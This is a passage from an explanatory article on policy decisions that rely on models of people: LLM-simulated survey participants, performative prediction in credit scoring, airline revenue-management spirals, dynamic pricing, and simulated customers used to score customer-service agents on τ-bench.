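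Better language models may not solve the problem on their own. In Lin and colleagues' film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models drifted least, perhaps because they are worse at inferring a coherent person from hints. Lin and colleagues did not compare their simulated effects with human ones, so although their repair makes the two groups comparable, they have not shown that the simulated effects are right.

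### Effects about twice too large

In a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar had GPT-4, by then an old model, predict how people responded to each treatment in 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. According to the economist Steve Bickley, the model was often good at ranking treatments but predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. Gui and Toubia cite a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, from an earlier version of the study. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reports that three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in 156 psychology and management experiments, but at two to three times their real size.

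How a simulation's errors affect a decision depends on what the options cost. Suppose a town of 100,000 people values each extra flu vaccination at 40 dollars, so that raising the vaccination rate by one percentage point is worth 40,000 dollars. Suppose also that the simulation doubles the size of every effect.

| Campaign | Cost | Simulated effect | Predicted net gain | Real effect | Real net gain |
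|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 40,000 | 4 points | 120,000 | 2 points | 40,000 |
| Phone calls | 100,000 | 6 points | 140,000 | 3 points | 20,000 |
| Home visits | 260,000 | 8 points | 60,000 | 4 points | −100,000 |

The simulation ranks the three effects correctly. If the campaigns all cost the same and the town had to run one, it would choose the best, with no regret but a large shortfall. With these costs, however, the town chooses phone calls when letters are better. If home visits were the only option, it would adopt them and lose 100,000 dollars. When a simulation doubles the effects, a campaign that should be rejected looks worthwhile if its cost is between one and two times its real benefit.

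Halving every simulated effect would correct this table, but the factor of two is an average, and inflation varies between interventions. If effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 puts two randomly chosen interventions in the right order about 82% of the time. Rival versions of one letter probably have more similar effects than treatments from 70 different experiments, so their order is easier to get wrong. Picking the highest of many simulated effects also adds the optimiser's curse to the average inflation.

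Inflated effects also lead researchers to recruit too few people for real trials. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects twice the true effect recruits a quarter of the people required. A trial meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect then has about a 29% chance.

Survey answers are also easier to predict than actions. GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large field experiments, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the *Nature* study in the German newspaper taz. Li and Ji (2026) suggest one reason in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used three small models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a real experiment with 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The experiment measured action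 by a task that planted trees. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among the simulated ones, and up to 0.75 with some prompts. When Li and Ji rewrote the messages to argue the opposite, simulated beliefs generally moved the right way, but simulated actions followed no consistent pattern.

Their main finding is that a simulator can reproduce people's answers fairly well and still misestimate treatment effects. An analyst without trial results usually checks whether simulated people answer like real ones. On that test, the language models did about as well as simple regressions fitted to the data, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Li and Ji then chose prompts as such an analyst would, by how well they reproduced the answers of untreated people. The prompt that did best, which included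 answers from similar respondents, increased the error in treatment effects in 8 of 9 cases. In the worst case, the error for action rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments and improved the match with human answers by 36% in experiments the models had not seen. But policymakers need to know whether predictions of treatment effects improve as much, which is a separate question.

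### Using simulation before a trial

The best argument for simulated people is that they let policymakers cheaply try ideas that nobody would pay to test on real people. A health department could simulate 200 versions of a letter, send the best five to a random sample of residents, and calculate costs and benefits from the residents' responses alone. Errors in the simulation could then make the department miss a good letter, but could not make it adopt one because of wrongly predicted benefits. Li and Ji recommend this kind of screening. Ashokkumar's team also found that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better predictions than either did alone, even though human forecasters overestimate effects too.

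Simulation can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes adding model predictions to real randomised experiments instead of replacing the participants. For example, a researcher could have a model predict each participant's outcome from facts recorded before the trial, then subtract a suitably scaled prediction from the real outcome. Because the prediction does not depend on who gets the treatment, its errors are balanced between the groups and do not bias the result. If predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, the trial needs a quarter fewer participants.

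Some uses of simulations don't require an accurate estimate of a policy's effect. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study with emergency planners, found that simulations can become useful when their design fits how the institution already works. For example, if a simulated evacuation shows a crowd stuck at a locked gate, planners can check the actual gate.

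### Preconditions for use in policymaking

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that even an accurate simulator of people can be used to harm them. A model of how immigrants respond to support policies could help a government design better services, or help it find the most effective way to deport people. Ashokkumar's team tested a similar danger by asking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. A model may still be able to rank such posts even if it refuses to write them.

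Luo and colleagues argue that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Data on these groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a model that fits the data better may simply reproduce that discrimination. For example, if immigrants have avoided clinics for fear of arrest, a model fitted to clinic records will predict that they have little need for clinics. Luo and colleagues would not give such a model a significant role in a decision unless its developers had checked it against the community's own accounts and stated what it leaves out.

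Their second precondition is participation. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the results before anyone bases a recommendation on them. The third is accountability, which requires a public record of who made each choice, a way for affected people to challenge the simulation's use, and validation by someone other than whoever commissioned the simulation.

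Independent validation would do most to prevent the errors described above, if the validator has results from real experiments. A validator who only compared simulated answers with surveys would make the mistake that Li and Ji describe. Community accounts are also a weak test of predicted behaviour, since what people said about climate change in Li and Ji's data revealed little about what they did. These accounts are better at exposing a reason that the simulation leaves out, such as the fear of arrest.

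Participation also takes time and money, which removes some of the advantage of simulating people. A town that has already gathered its residents to design a simulation of the pool could ask them about the fee. Requiring participation makes more sense for large decisions that nobody can test in advance, such as the rules for the next pandemic, where the choice of what to simulate determines much of the result.

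## Scoring rules that change the people they score

A policy can change real people as well as simulated ones. When a bank starts refusing loans to people below a certain credit score, some customers pay off a credit card just before they apply. Their scores rise although they are no more likely to repay, so the score predicts repayment less well than it did in the data the bank used to choose the rule.

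In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a formal framework, which they called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out its main parts. A rule has parameters θ, such as a cut-off. The distribution map D gives, for each rule, the population that results from using it, so D(θ) is the mix of people and outcomes the lender will face if it adopts θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the cost of applying the rule to a person z, for instance 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The performative risk is the average loss once people have reacted:

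PR(θ) = E over z drawn from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

Because θ appears twice, the lender can lower this risk by judging the present population better or by steering people into a population that is easier to judge. Ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed, so it leaves out steering. The population model must also describe how people would react to every rule the lender might choose, but the lender has seen reactions only to the rules it has used.

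### A cut-off at 60

Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants would repay a loan only if their original score is above 50. The lender believes that applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, without becoming any more likely to repay, and will do so whenever it gets them a loan. If so, with a cut-off of 50, everyone between 40 and 50 would raise their score to 50 and get a loan they won't repay. The lender therefore sets the cut-off at 60. It expects applicants between 50 and 60 to raise their scores to 60 and those below 50 to fall short, so it expects to make no mistakes.

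In fact, only half of the applicants react, so half of those between 50 and 60 stay where they are. The lender rejects these people, who make up 5% of all applicants, although all of them are creditworthy.

The shortfall is 5 percentage points, but the regret depends on how many people react. If a share s of applicants react, a cut-off c between 50 and 60 leads to mistakes on this percentage of applicants:

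s(60 − c) + (1 − s)(c − 50)

The percentage of applicants who receive bad loans is s(60 − c), and the percentage who are creditworthy but turned away is (1 − s)(c − 50). When exactly half react, the total is 5% at every cut-off from 50 to 60, so the lender has no regret if both mistakes cost the same. The cut-off then only determines how the mistakes are divided between bad loans, which hurt the lender, and rejections, which hurt creditworthy applicants. If 20% react, a cut-off of 60 produces mistakes on 8% of applicants and a cut-off of 50 on only 2%.

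The performative optimum is the rule with the lowest performative risk. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the population it produces. Neither property implies the other. For example, a stable rule can fall short of the optimum. Suppose everyone reacts and the lender sets the cut-off at 55. People with scores between 45 and 55 all raise them to 55. Half of them are not creditworthy, so 5% of all applicants get bad loans. No other cut-off would do better on the resulting data, since raising it past 55 would turn away as many creditworthy people as uncreditworthy ones. The cut-off of 55 is therefore stable, but a cut-off of 60 would produce no mistakes, because the people who raised their scores to meet it would be those between 50 and 60, who are all creditworthy.

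Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a lender can check whether its rule is stable using only the data that rule produces, but to check whether it is optimal, the lender would need to know how people would react to every other rule. In practice, lenders refit their rules on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this retraining converges to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough and the population does not react too sharply to small changes in the rule. A yes-or-no decision at a cut-off doesn't meet the smoothness condition.

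### Applicants who are too rational

The lender assumes that everyone reacts, and reacts exactly. This assumption is standard in research on strategic classification, the study of rules that people try to game. It means that applicants know the rule perfectly and change their features whenever they would gain more from a positive decision than they would lose by changing. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption is a poor basis for choosing rules.

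If all applicants behaved as assumed, scores would pile up at the cut-off and leave an empty stretch just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did once pile up at the pass mark, but that was because teachers raised some students' marks over it. The pile-up disappeared after grading reforms in 2012, though students still had strong reasons to pass. In Kenya, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated digital lending and paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Participants who saw the exact weights in the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

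The assumption also leads to misleading advice about retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a single score and a cut-off, stable cut-offs exist if everybody reacts or if nobody does. If only some people react, no stable cut-off exists and retraining cycles. Suppose half of the lender's applicants react. The lender moves its cut-off in whole points and later learns who was creditworthy, including among the people it turned away. After each round, it adopts the cut-off that would have made the fewest mistakes on that round's applicants.

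| Cut-off in force | Mistakes on these data with a cut-off of 50 | Mistakes on these data with a cut-off one point higher | Next cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1% | 51 |
| 51 | 4.5% | 2% | 52 |
| 52 | 4% | 3% | 53 |
| 53 | 3.5% | 4% | 50 |

Each time, the lender expects to make mistakes on between 1% and 3.5% of applicants but makes them on 5%. The cycle doesn't fade as the population gets closer to the assumption. If 99% of applicants react and the lender moves in very small steps, the cut-off still swings between 50 and almost 55.

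Under mild conditions, a lender who assumes perfect rationality also sets a cut-off at least as high as it would under any other assumption in a class that Jagadeesan and colleagues consider. The class covers every way of reacting in which nobody spends more on their score than acceptance is worth to them, and nobody loses a loan because the cut-off fell. The social burden, the average amount that a creditworthy person must spend to be accepted, is then also the highest in the class. In the example, it is zero at a cut-off of 50. At 60, creditworthy people have to gain one point on average, and a fifth of them have to raise their scores.

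Their replacement is the noisy-response model. Each applicant reacts perfectly to a cut-off that they have slightly misjudged, by an amount that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. People may now overshoot or undershoot, which smooths away the pile and the gap. Stable rules exist even when some people don't react, and the best cut-off for a lender who uses this model imposes less burden than the standard one. Misjudgements are as often too low as too high, so about half of the people who try will aim too low, however small σ is. A lender counting its mistakes would see the same result if half of them had never reacted.

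The lender still needs a value for σ. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, which avoids trying out bad rules on the public. They also prove an upper bound on the mistakes added by an error in σ, but the bound is loose. With a single score and an estimate of σ² that is 1% off, it allows the share of wrong decisions to rise by 10 percentage points. Their more useful result is that the lender need only study people who could plausibly cross the cut-off. If these people are a tenth of all applicants, the lender needs about a hundredth as many observations.

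### When a wrong response model beats none

A lender could avoid modelling reactions by trying many rules and keeping the one that works best. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, compare this with a procedure that relies on a model they expect to be wrong:

1. Use a range of different rules and record how people respond to each.
2. Fit a simple model of the response, for example one with a single number for how far people will go to be accepted.
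3. Find the rule that would be best if the fitted model were correct.

They show that the regret of the resulting rule is at most twice the sum of the misspecification error and the sampling error. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all rules, between the true performative risk and the risk the model would predict if fitted to unlimited data. The sampling error comes from fitting the model to limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the model can make the chosen rule look better than it is and the truly best rule look worse than it is.

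With a response model, sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of observations. For a leading method without one, the bound on regret shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters in the rule. Ignoring constants, a rule with five parameters needs about a million observations to bring that bound down to 0.1, while the sampling error falls to 0.1 with about a hundred. If the model's misspecification error is 0.05, it adds 0.1 to the regret bound for the model-based method. That method still has the better guarantee until the lender has roughly a million observations. After that, the method without a model has the better guarantee, because the model-based bound never drops below 0.1.

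In the lending example, Lin and Zrnic's method fits the response by counting the people who appear exactly at the cut-off. If 20% of applicants react, 2% of all applicants appear there. A lender who wrongly assumes that everyone reacts will conclude that people can raise their scores by only 2 points, and will set the cut-off at 52. The table gives the percentage of applicants each approach misjudges.

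| Share who react | Ignore reactions (cut-off 50) | Fit the wrong model | Assume everyone gains up to 10 points (cut-off 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 3.2% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 8% | 3.2% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The fitted model is wrong in every row but the last, and another approach does better in the rows for 20% and 80%. But its mistake rate never exceeds 5%, while each of the others can reach 10%. In the row for 20%, the model predicts no mistakes at its chosen cut-off, but the actual rate is 3.2%. This is the largest gap between predicted and actual mistakes at any cut-off. The bound on regret is twice that gap, or 6.4 points, while the actual regret is 1.2.

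Lin and Zrnic tested the procedure on simulated populations. Regret quickly fell towards zero when the model was right. When the true response curved away from the model, regret fell just as quickly but levelled off above zero. The methods without a model improved slowly, and plain retraining settled early on a worse rule. Lin and Zrnic chose how, and how far, these populations departed from the model, so the tests don't show how wrong real lenders' response models are. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups, which the average loss would hide.

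Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, keep the assumed response model but guard against errors in it. They optimise for the worst case within a Kullback-Leibler ball around the population that the model predicts for each rule. In one simple case, this amounts to adding a penalty that keeps the rule closer to zero to account for doubt about people's reactions.

Xue and Sun tested this on credit records with nine features, three of which applicants could alter. The model assumed that people react with a strength of 0.5, and they varied the true strength around that figure. As they enlarged the ball, the loss became more even across strengths. The robust rule's advantage in the worst case was greater when the true strength could lie further from 0.5. In a second experiment, the model described the reactions in two features correctly and wrongly treated the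 other seven as fixed. The robust rule did better in the worst case when the reactions in those seven could reach a third of a unit or more in either direction, and worse when the model was right. Both experiments test a mild kind of error, because the model has the form of the reaction right and only its strength wrong.

This method would not help the lender with the cut-off at 60. The lender's model puts nobody between 50 and 60, because it assumes that everyone there has moved. As with the treatment trials, the ball cannot include cases that the model rules out, so the real population, in which half of those people stayed put, lies outside it whatever the radius. This form of robustness therefore fails when the model assumes the exact reactions that Jagadeesan and colleagues criticise. Xue and Sun suggest, as future work, a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which would allow populations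 that the model rules out.

To choose the radius, they propose that the lender list the response models it considers plausible and take the smallest ball that contains them all at the scoring rule it would end up choosing. A lender can probably write such a list more easily than a health official can guess how a distant town differs from a trial.

### Trade-offs that change after the loans are made

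A scoring rule can change people's prospects as well as their scores, because a loan can affect whether its holder is able to repay the next one. Lenders often work out a set of Pareto-optimal policies, in which no policy can be made fairer without reducing the lender's profit, and then pick one. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) evaluate each of these policies on the population it produces. They find that a policy from the set can be dominated after deployment, meaning that a fairer policy does at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on at least one of them.

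Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 25 dollars and a default costs it 100, so it breaks even on a person with an 80% chance of repaying. If she repays, her chance next time rises to 90%, and the lender expects to earn 12.50 from her second loan. If she defaults, the lender doesn't lend to her again. Accepting her is therefore worth 10 dollars on average in the next round, whereas if the lender rejects her, it would still only break even on her. A fairness rule that makes the lender accept people in a disadvantaged group who are slightly below the break-even point costs it almost nothing at first and earns it money later.

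Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every policy that gives fairness less than a certain weight is dominated. The proof assumes that the fairness rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, and that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than rejecting them would. If the rule may also reduce acceptances in the advantaged group, the gain on the disadvantaged group has to outweigh the loss on the advantaged group. With real credit scores and simulated changes after each loan, policies with a small weight on fairness were dominated when the lender counted costs only for people it accepted.

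A gain for the lender may not be a gain for borrowers. If the lender counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as a mistake, as well as lending to someone who defaults, then either decision about a person with a 50% chance of repaying will be wrong half the time. If a bad loan then cuts her chance to 10%, the lender can reject her and be right 90% of the time, so its measured accuracy improves because she is worse off.

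### An airline that learns from its own sales

The lender's retraining goes in circles, but retraining can also make a policy steadily worse. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how this happens to airlines. An airline sells some seats at a discount and protects the rest for full-fare customers. The standard method, Littlewood's rule, protects another seat as long as the full fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, exceeds the discount fare. The airline estimates that chance from past full-fare sales.

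The rule treats full-fare demand as fixed, but many travellers are flexible and pay full fare only when the discount seats have gone. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, sold at 100 dollars or at a discount fare of 50 dollars. Twenty business travellers always pay full fare and book last. Sixty flexible travellers and 20 who will pay only the discount fare book before them, mixed evenly. The airline protects 84 seats for full-fare sale on the first flight, and on each later flight it protects as many seats as it sold at full fare on the one before.

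| Flight | Seats protected | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 68 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 68 | 56 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 56 | 47 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 6,650 |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 6,500 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 6,000 |

On the first flight, 16 people buy at the discount, of whom 12 are flexible. The other 48 flexible travellers and the 20 business travellers pay full fare, and 16 protected seats fly empty. The manager concludes that the airline protected too many seats and releases 16 more for discount sale. More flexible travellers then find a discount seat, so full-fare sales fall again. This repeats until only 20 seats are protected. The forecast then matches sales exactly, so the manager sees no reason in the data to change the number. The airline now earns a quarter less than the 8,000 dollars it would make by offering no discount seats.

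Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, simulated a flight with random demand, 100 seats, and a discount fare of 0.7 times the full fare. The best protection level was 95. The manager's original model, which left out flexible travellers, gave 70, a moderate mistake. When the manager kept updating the level from full-fare sales, it drifted down over hundreds of flights to the worst possible value, which was far worse than keeping the original model. Littlewood's rule is correct if no travellers are flexible and all the discount customers book first. Updating then does no such harm, provided the airline records everyone who asks for a full-fare ticket.

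### A shop that learns from its own prices

In a pricing problem, by contrast, the same repeated refitting of a wrong model leads to the right answer. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) studies a seller who doesn't know the demand curve and wrongly assumes it is a straight line. In each round, she charges her current price for a while and then a slightly different one. She draws a line through the demand at the two prices, calculates the best price for that line, and charges it in the next round.

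Suppose that true demand at price p is 100 × exp(−p/50). This curve flattens as the price rises, and the best price is 50. A seller starts at a price of 100 and tests price changes small enough to measure the slope exactly.

| Round | Price | Demand | Revenue | Demand at a price of zero, according to her line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 13.5 | 1,353 | 41 |
| 2 | 75.00 | 22.3 | 1,673 | 56 |
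| 3 | 62.50 | 28.7 | 1,791 | 64 |
| 4 | 56.25 | 32.5 | 1,826 | 69 |
| 5 | 53.13 | 34.6 | 1,836 | 71 |
| Eventually | 50.00 | 36.8 | 1,839 | 74 |

The distance from the best price halves every round. Her line never becomes correct, and at a price of zero it underestimates demand by about a quarter even at the end. But near the price she is charging, it has both the right level and the right slope, and whether a small price change would raise revenue depends on nothing else. If D(p) is demand and D′(p) its slope, the next price is

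p − (D(p) + p × D′(p)) / (2D′(p))

The bracket D(p) + p × D′(p) is the slope of true revenue. Since D′(p) is negative, the seller moves in the direction that raises true revenue and stops only at its peak, where the slope is zero. Besbes and Zeevi prove that the prices converge to the best one for a wide class of demand curves, even with random noise, if the price tests shrink slowly and each round uses enough customers. The revenue lost over T periods grows no faster than √T times a logarithmic factor, which is close to the best possible rate for a seller who knows that demand is a straight line.

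In simulations with modest noise and medium-sized price tests, the linear method earned on average 95% of the best possible revenue after 1,000 periods when demand was linear or S-shaped, and 96% when it was exponential. With twice the noise and price tests half as large, the average fell to 80% for S-shaped demand and 91% for linear demand. The price tests have to be large enough for the method to estimate the slope of demand despite the noise.

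The result no longer holds if the seller's model has one adjustable number instead of two. Suppose she correctly fixes demand at a price of zero at 100 and estimates only the slope. Her price settles at about 34.70, and she earns 6% less than the maximum revenue. With other demand curves her prices would swing back and forth forever, and Besbes and Zeevi note that a seller might mistake the swings for changes in the market. They liken a price that settles in the wrong place to the airline's spiral.

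Fitting the line to all past data can also do harm, because sales at distant prices pull it away from the true slope at the present price. In one simulation, the best price was 2 and the seller began at 4.50. When she used all her data, her most common price after 10,000 periods was 2.75, which costs about 5% of revenue. When she used only the latest round, her prices clustered around 2 but varied more, because each fit relied on fewer sales.

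The shop and the airline both refit a wrong model to data that their own decisions have shaped. The shop's model has a term for the effect of price, and small deliberate price changes keep that term accurate where it matters. The airline's model has no term for the effect of the protection level on full-fare sales. More flights improve the estimate of those sales at the present level, but the airline uses that estimate as if it held at every level.

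The airline could copy the shop by alternating between two protection levels. In the example, protecting 60 seats instead of 56 loses four discount sales, worth 200 dollars, and gains three full-fare sales, worth 300. A manager who compared revenue on the two sorts of flight would keep raising the level until there were no discount seats left.

Small experiments don't correct every rule. Besbes and Zeevi assume that demand changes smoothly with price. In the shop where every buyer values the item at exactly 10 dollars, demand would fall to zero in a test at 10.01, and a line through the two points would be useless. Lenders have another problem, because they see repayment only from people who got a loan. A lender that tries a cut-off of 59 on some applicants and 60 on others will learn whether those at 59 repay, but it has to lend to some people at 52 to find out about them.

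## Customer-service agents measured on simulated customers

A company that wants an AI agent to answer its customers needs to know how often the agent will solve their problems. Testing it on real customers is slow, and its failures annoy them, so developers usually have a language model play the customers. The policy is then the agent's behaviour, and the population model is this language model, called a user simulator. If the agent stays fixed during the test, the only harm from a poor simulator is a wrong estimate of the agent's performance. When developers also train the agent on simulated customers, there is a further risk that it adapts to the simulator's quirks.

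### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task combines five things:

1. Instructions for the customer, which the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one on sale, have the price difference put on a gift card, and know the total refund.
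2. A database of customers, products and orders, or of flights and reservations.
3. A document of company rules that the agent must follow.
4. The agent, a language model that can write to the customer and use software tools to read and change the database.
5. A second language model that reads the instructions and plays the customer, one message at a time.

When the conversation ends, a program checks the result. The agent passes if the database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer wanted. There is no partial credit. If the simulated customer never mentions the gift card, the agent refunds the money some other way and fails.

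### 451 people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) paid 451 adults in the United States to play the customers, following the instructions and chatting with an agent built on the language model GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

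The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, passing 77.8% with the most favourable one. A company that relied on that simulator would overestimate the agent's pass rate with people by about 14 percentage points.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues compared the conversations on four dimensions, including communication style. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's.

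Real and simulated customers also differ in how they give out information. In one return, the person typed only a name and postcode, said little more unless asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three. When a simulated customer gives all the information at the start, the agent doesn't have to work out what is missing.

Simulators also differed from people in how they clarify. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, while a model trained to imitate users did so in only 3%. The last dimension is how customers react to errors. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, the person curtly repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do. The measure of this dimension is the weakest of the four, because Zhou and colleagues counted angry words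 and changes of plan anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Their User-Sim Index combines these comparisons. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. The index averages the four dimension scores with two others, which measure how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's and how closely the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks.

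| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Gap in agent's success (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 12.5 | 69.5 |
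| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 13.9 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored ten points higher than the far more capable Claude Opus 4. The index rose with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models.

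For a company that wants to know its agent's success rate, the gap between the agent's success with simulated and human customers matters more than the index. As a simulated customer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human success rate as closely as a second group of people would have, although its messages were among the least human. GPT-5.1 wrote more like a person, but its error in the success rate was twice as large. So a simulator can be unlifelike in ways that hardly affect the agent, or its errors can cancel out. Nobody can tell which simulators give accurate success rates without human conversations to compare them with.

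GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed (by 1.11 points on a three-point scale) and for willingness to use the agent again (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale). Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

τ-bench's own pass mark disagreed with the participants as well. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even a perfect simulated customer would therefore leave the agent judged by the wrong goal, like the school cook's empty plates.

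### Difficulty, dialect and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o on τ-bench's shop tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the difference may have come from Sonnet 4.5 having seen the benchmark in its training data.

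Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for each group they wanted to compare. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, they ran every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on this set is therefore 50%.

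With the American participants it was 45.2%. The overall difference is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. The average gap across difficulty levels, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the true success rate would average 14% for tasks with no passes in five runs and 57% for tasks with three. The agent's surprising success on the hardest tasks may therefore be about half as large as it looks, but the choice of tasks explains little of the drop from 60% to 39% on tasks with three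 passes.

The simulator matched some people much better than others. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The third column of the table is the simulated success rate of 50% minus the agent's real success rate.

| Participants | Agent's success | Overstatement by the simulator (points) | Average gap across difficulty levels (points) |
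|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 | 17.6 |

The simulator predicted the agent's average success rate almost exactly for White speakers of Standard American English, but overestimated it by 11 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with the African American Vernacular English speakers, though there were only 22 people in the latter group. Among younger participants, the average gap was largest for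 African American Vernacular English speakers and for Indian participants.

The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The researchers cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because all participants in one group were White and all those in the other were Black. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

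### Paid people acting as customers

Both studies treat paid participants as the real population, but these participants were also playing a role. Real customers know which item they are returning and care where the refund goes, while a participant following a paragraph of instructions can miss a line, and τ-bench then counts a failure against the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with participants and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62% of the former and 40% of the latter to the user. If some of the participants' errors were slips in following the script, the agent would do better with real customers than with participants, and the simulator would overstate its performance by less than the studies suggest.

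The error could also go the other way. A study participant has not really been waiting two weeks for a refund, so they have less reason than a real customer to lose patience. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the human conversations that passed an automated quality check, which removed careless participants but may also have removed some who behaved like difficult customers.

Both studies were in English, and each tested only one agent with human customers. Zhou and colleagues had three human conversations per task, enough to estimate an overall success rate but not the rate on any one task. Other researchers have found faulty tasks and scoring in τ-bench, but these faults affect results with both simulated and human customers, so they matter more for the absolute success rates than for the comparison between the two.

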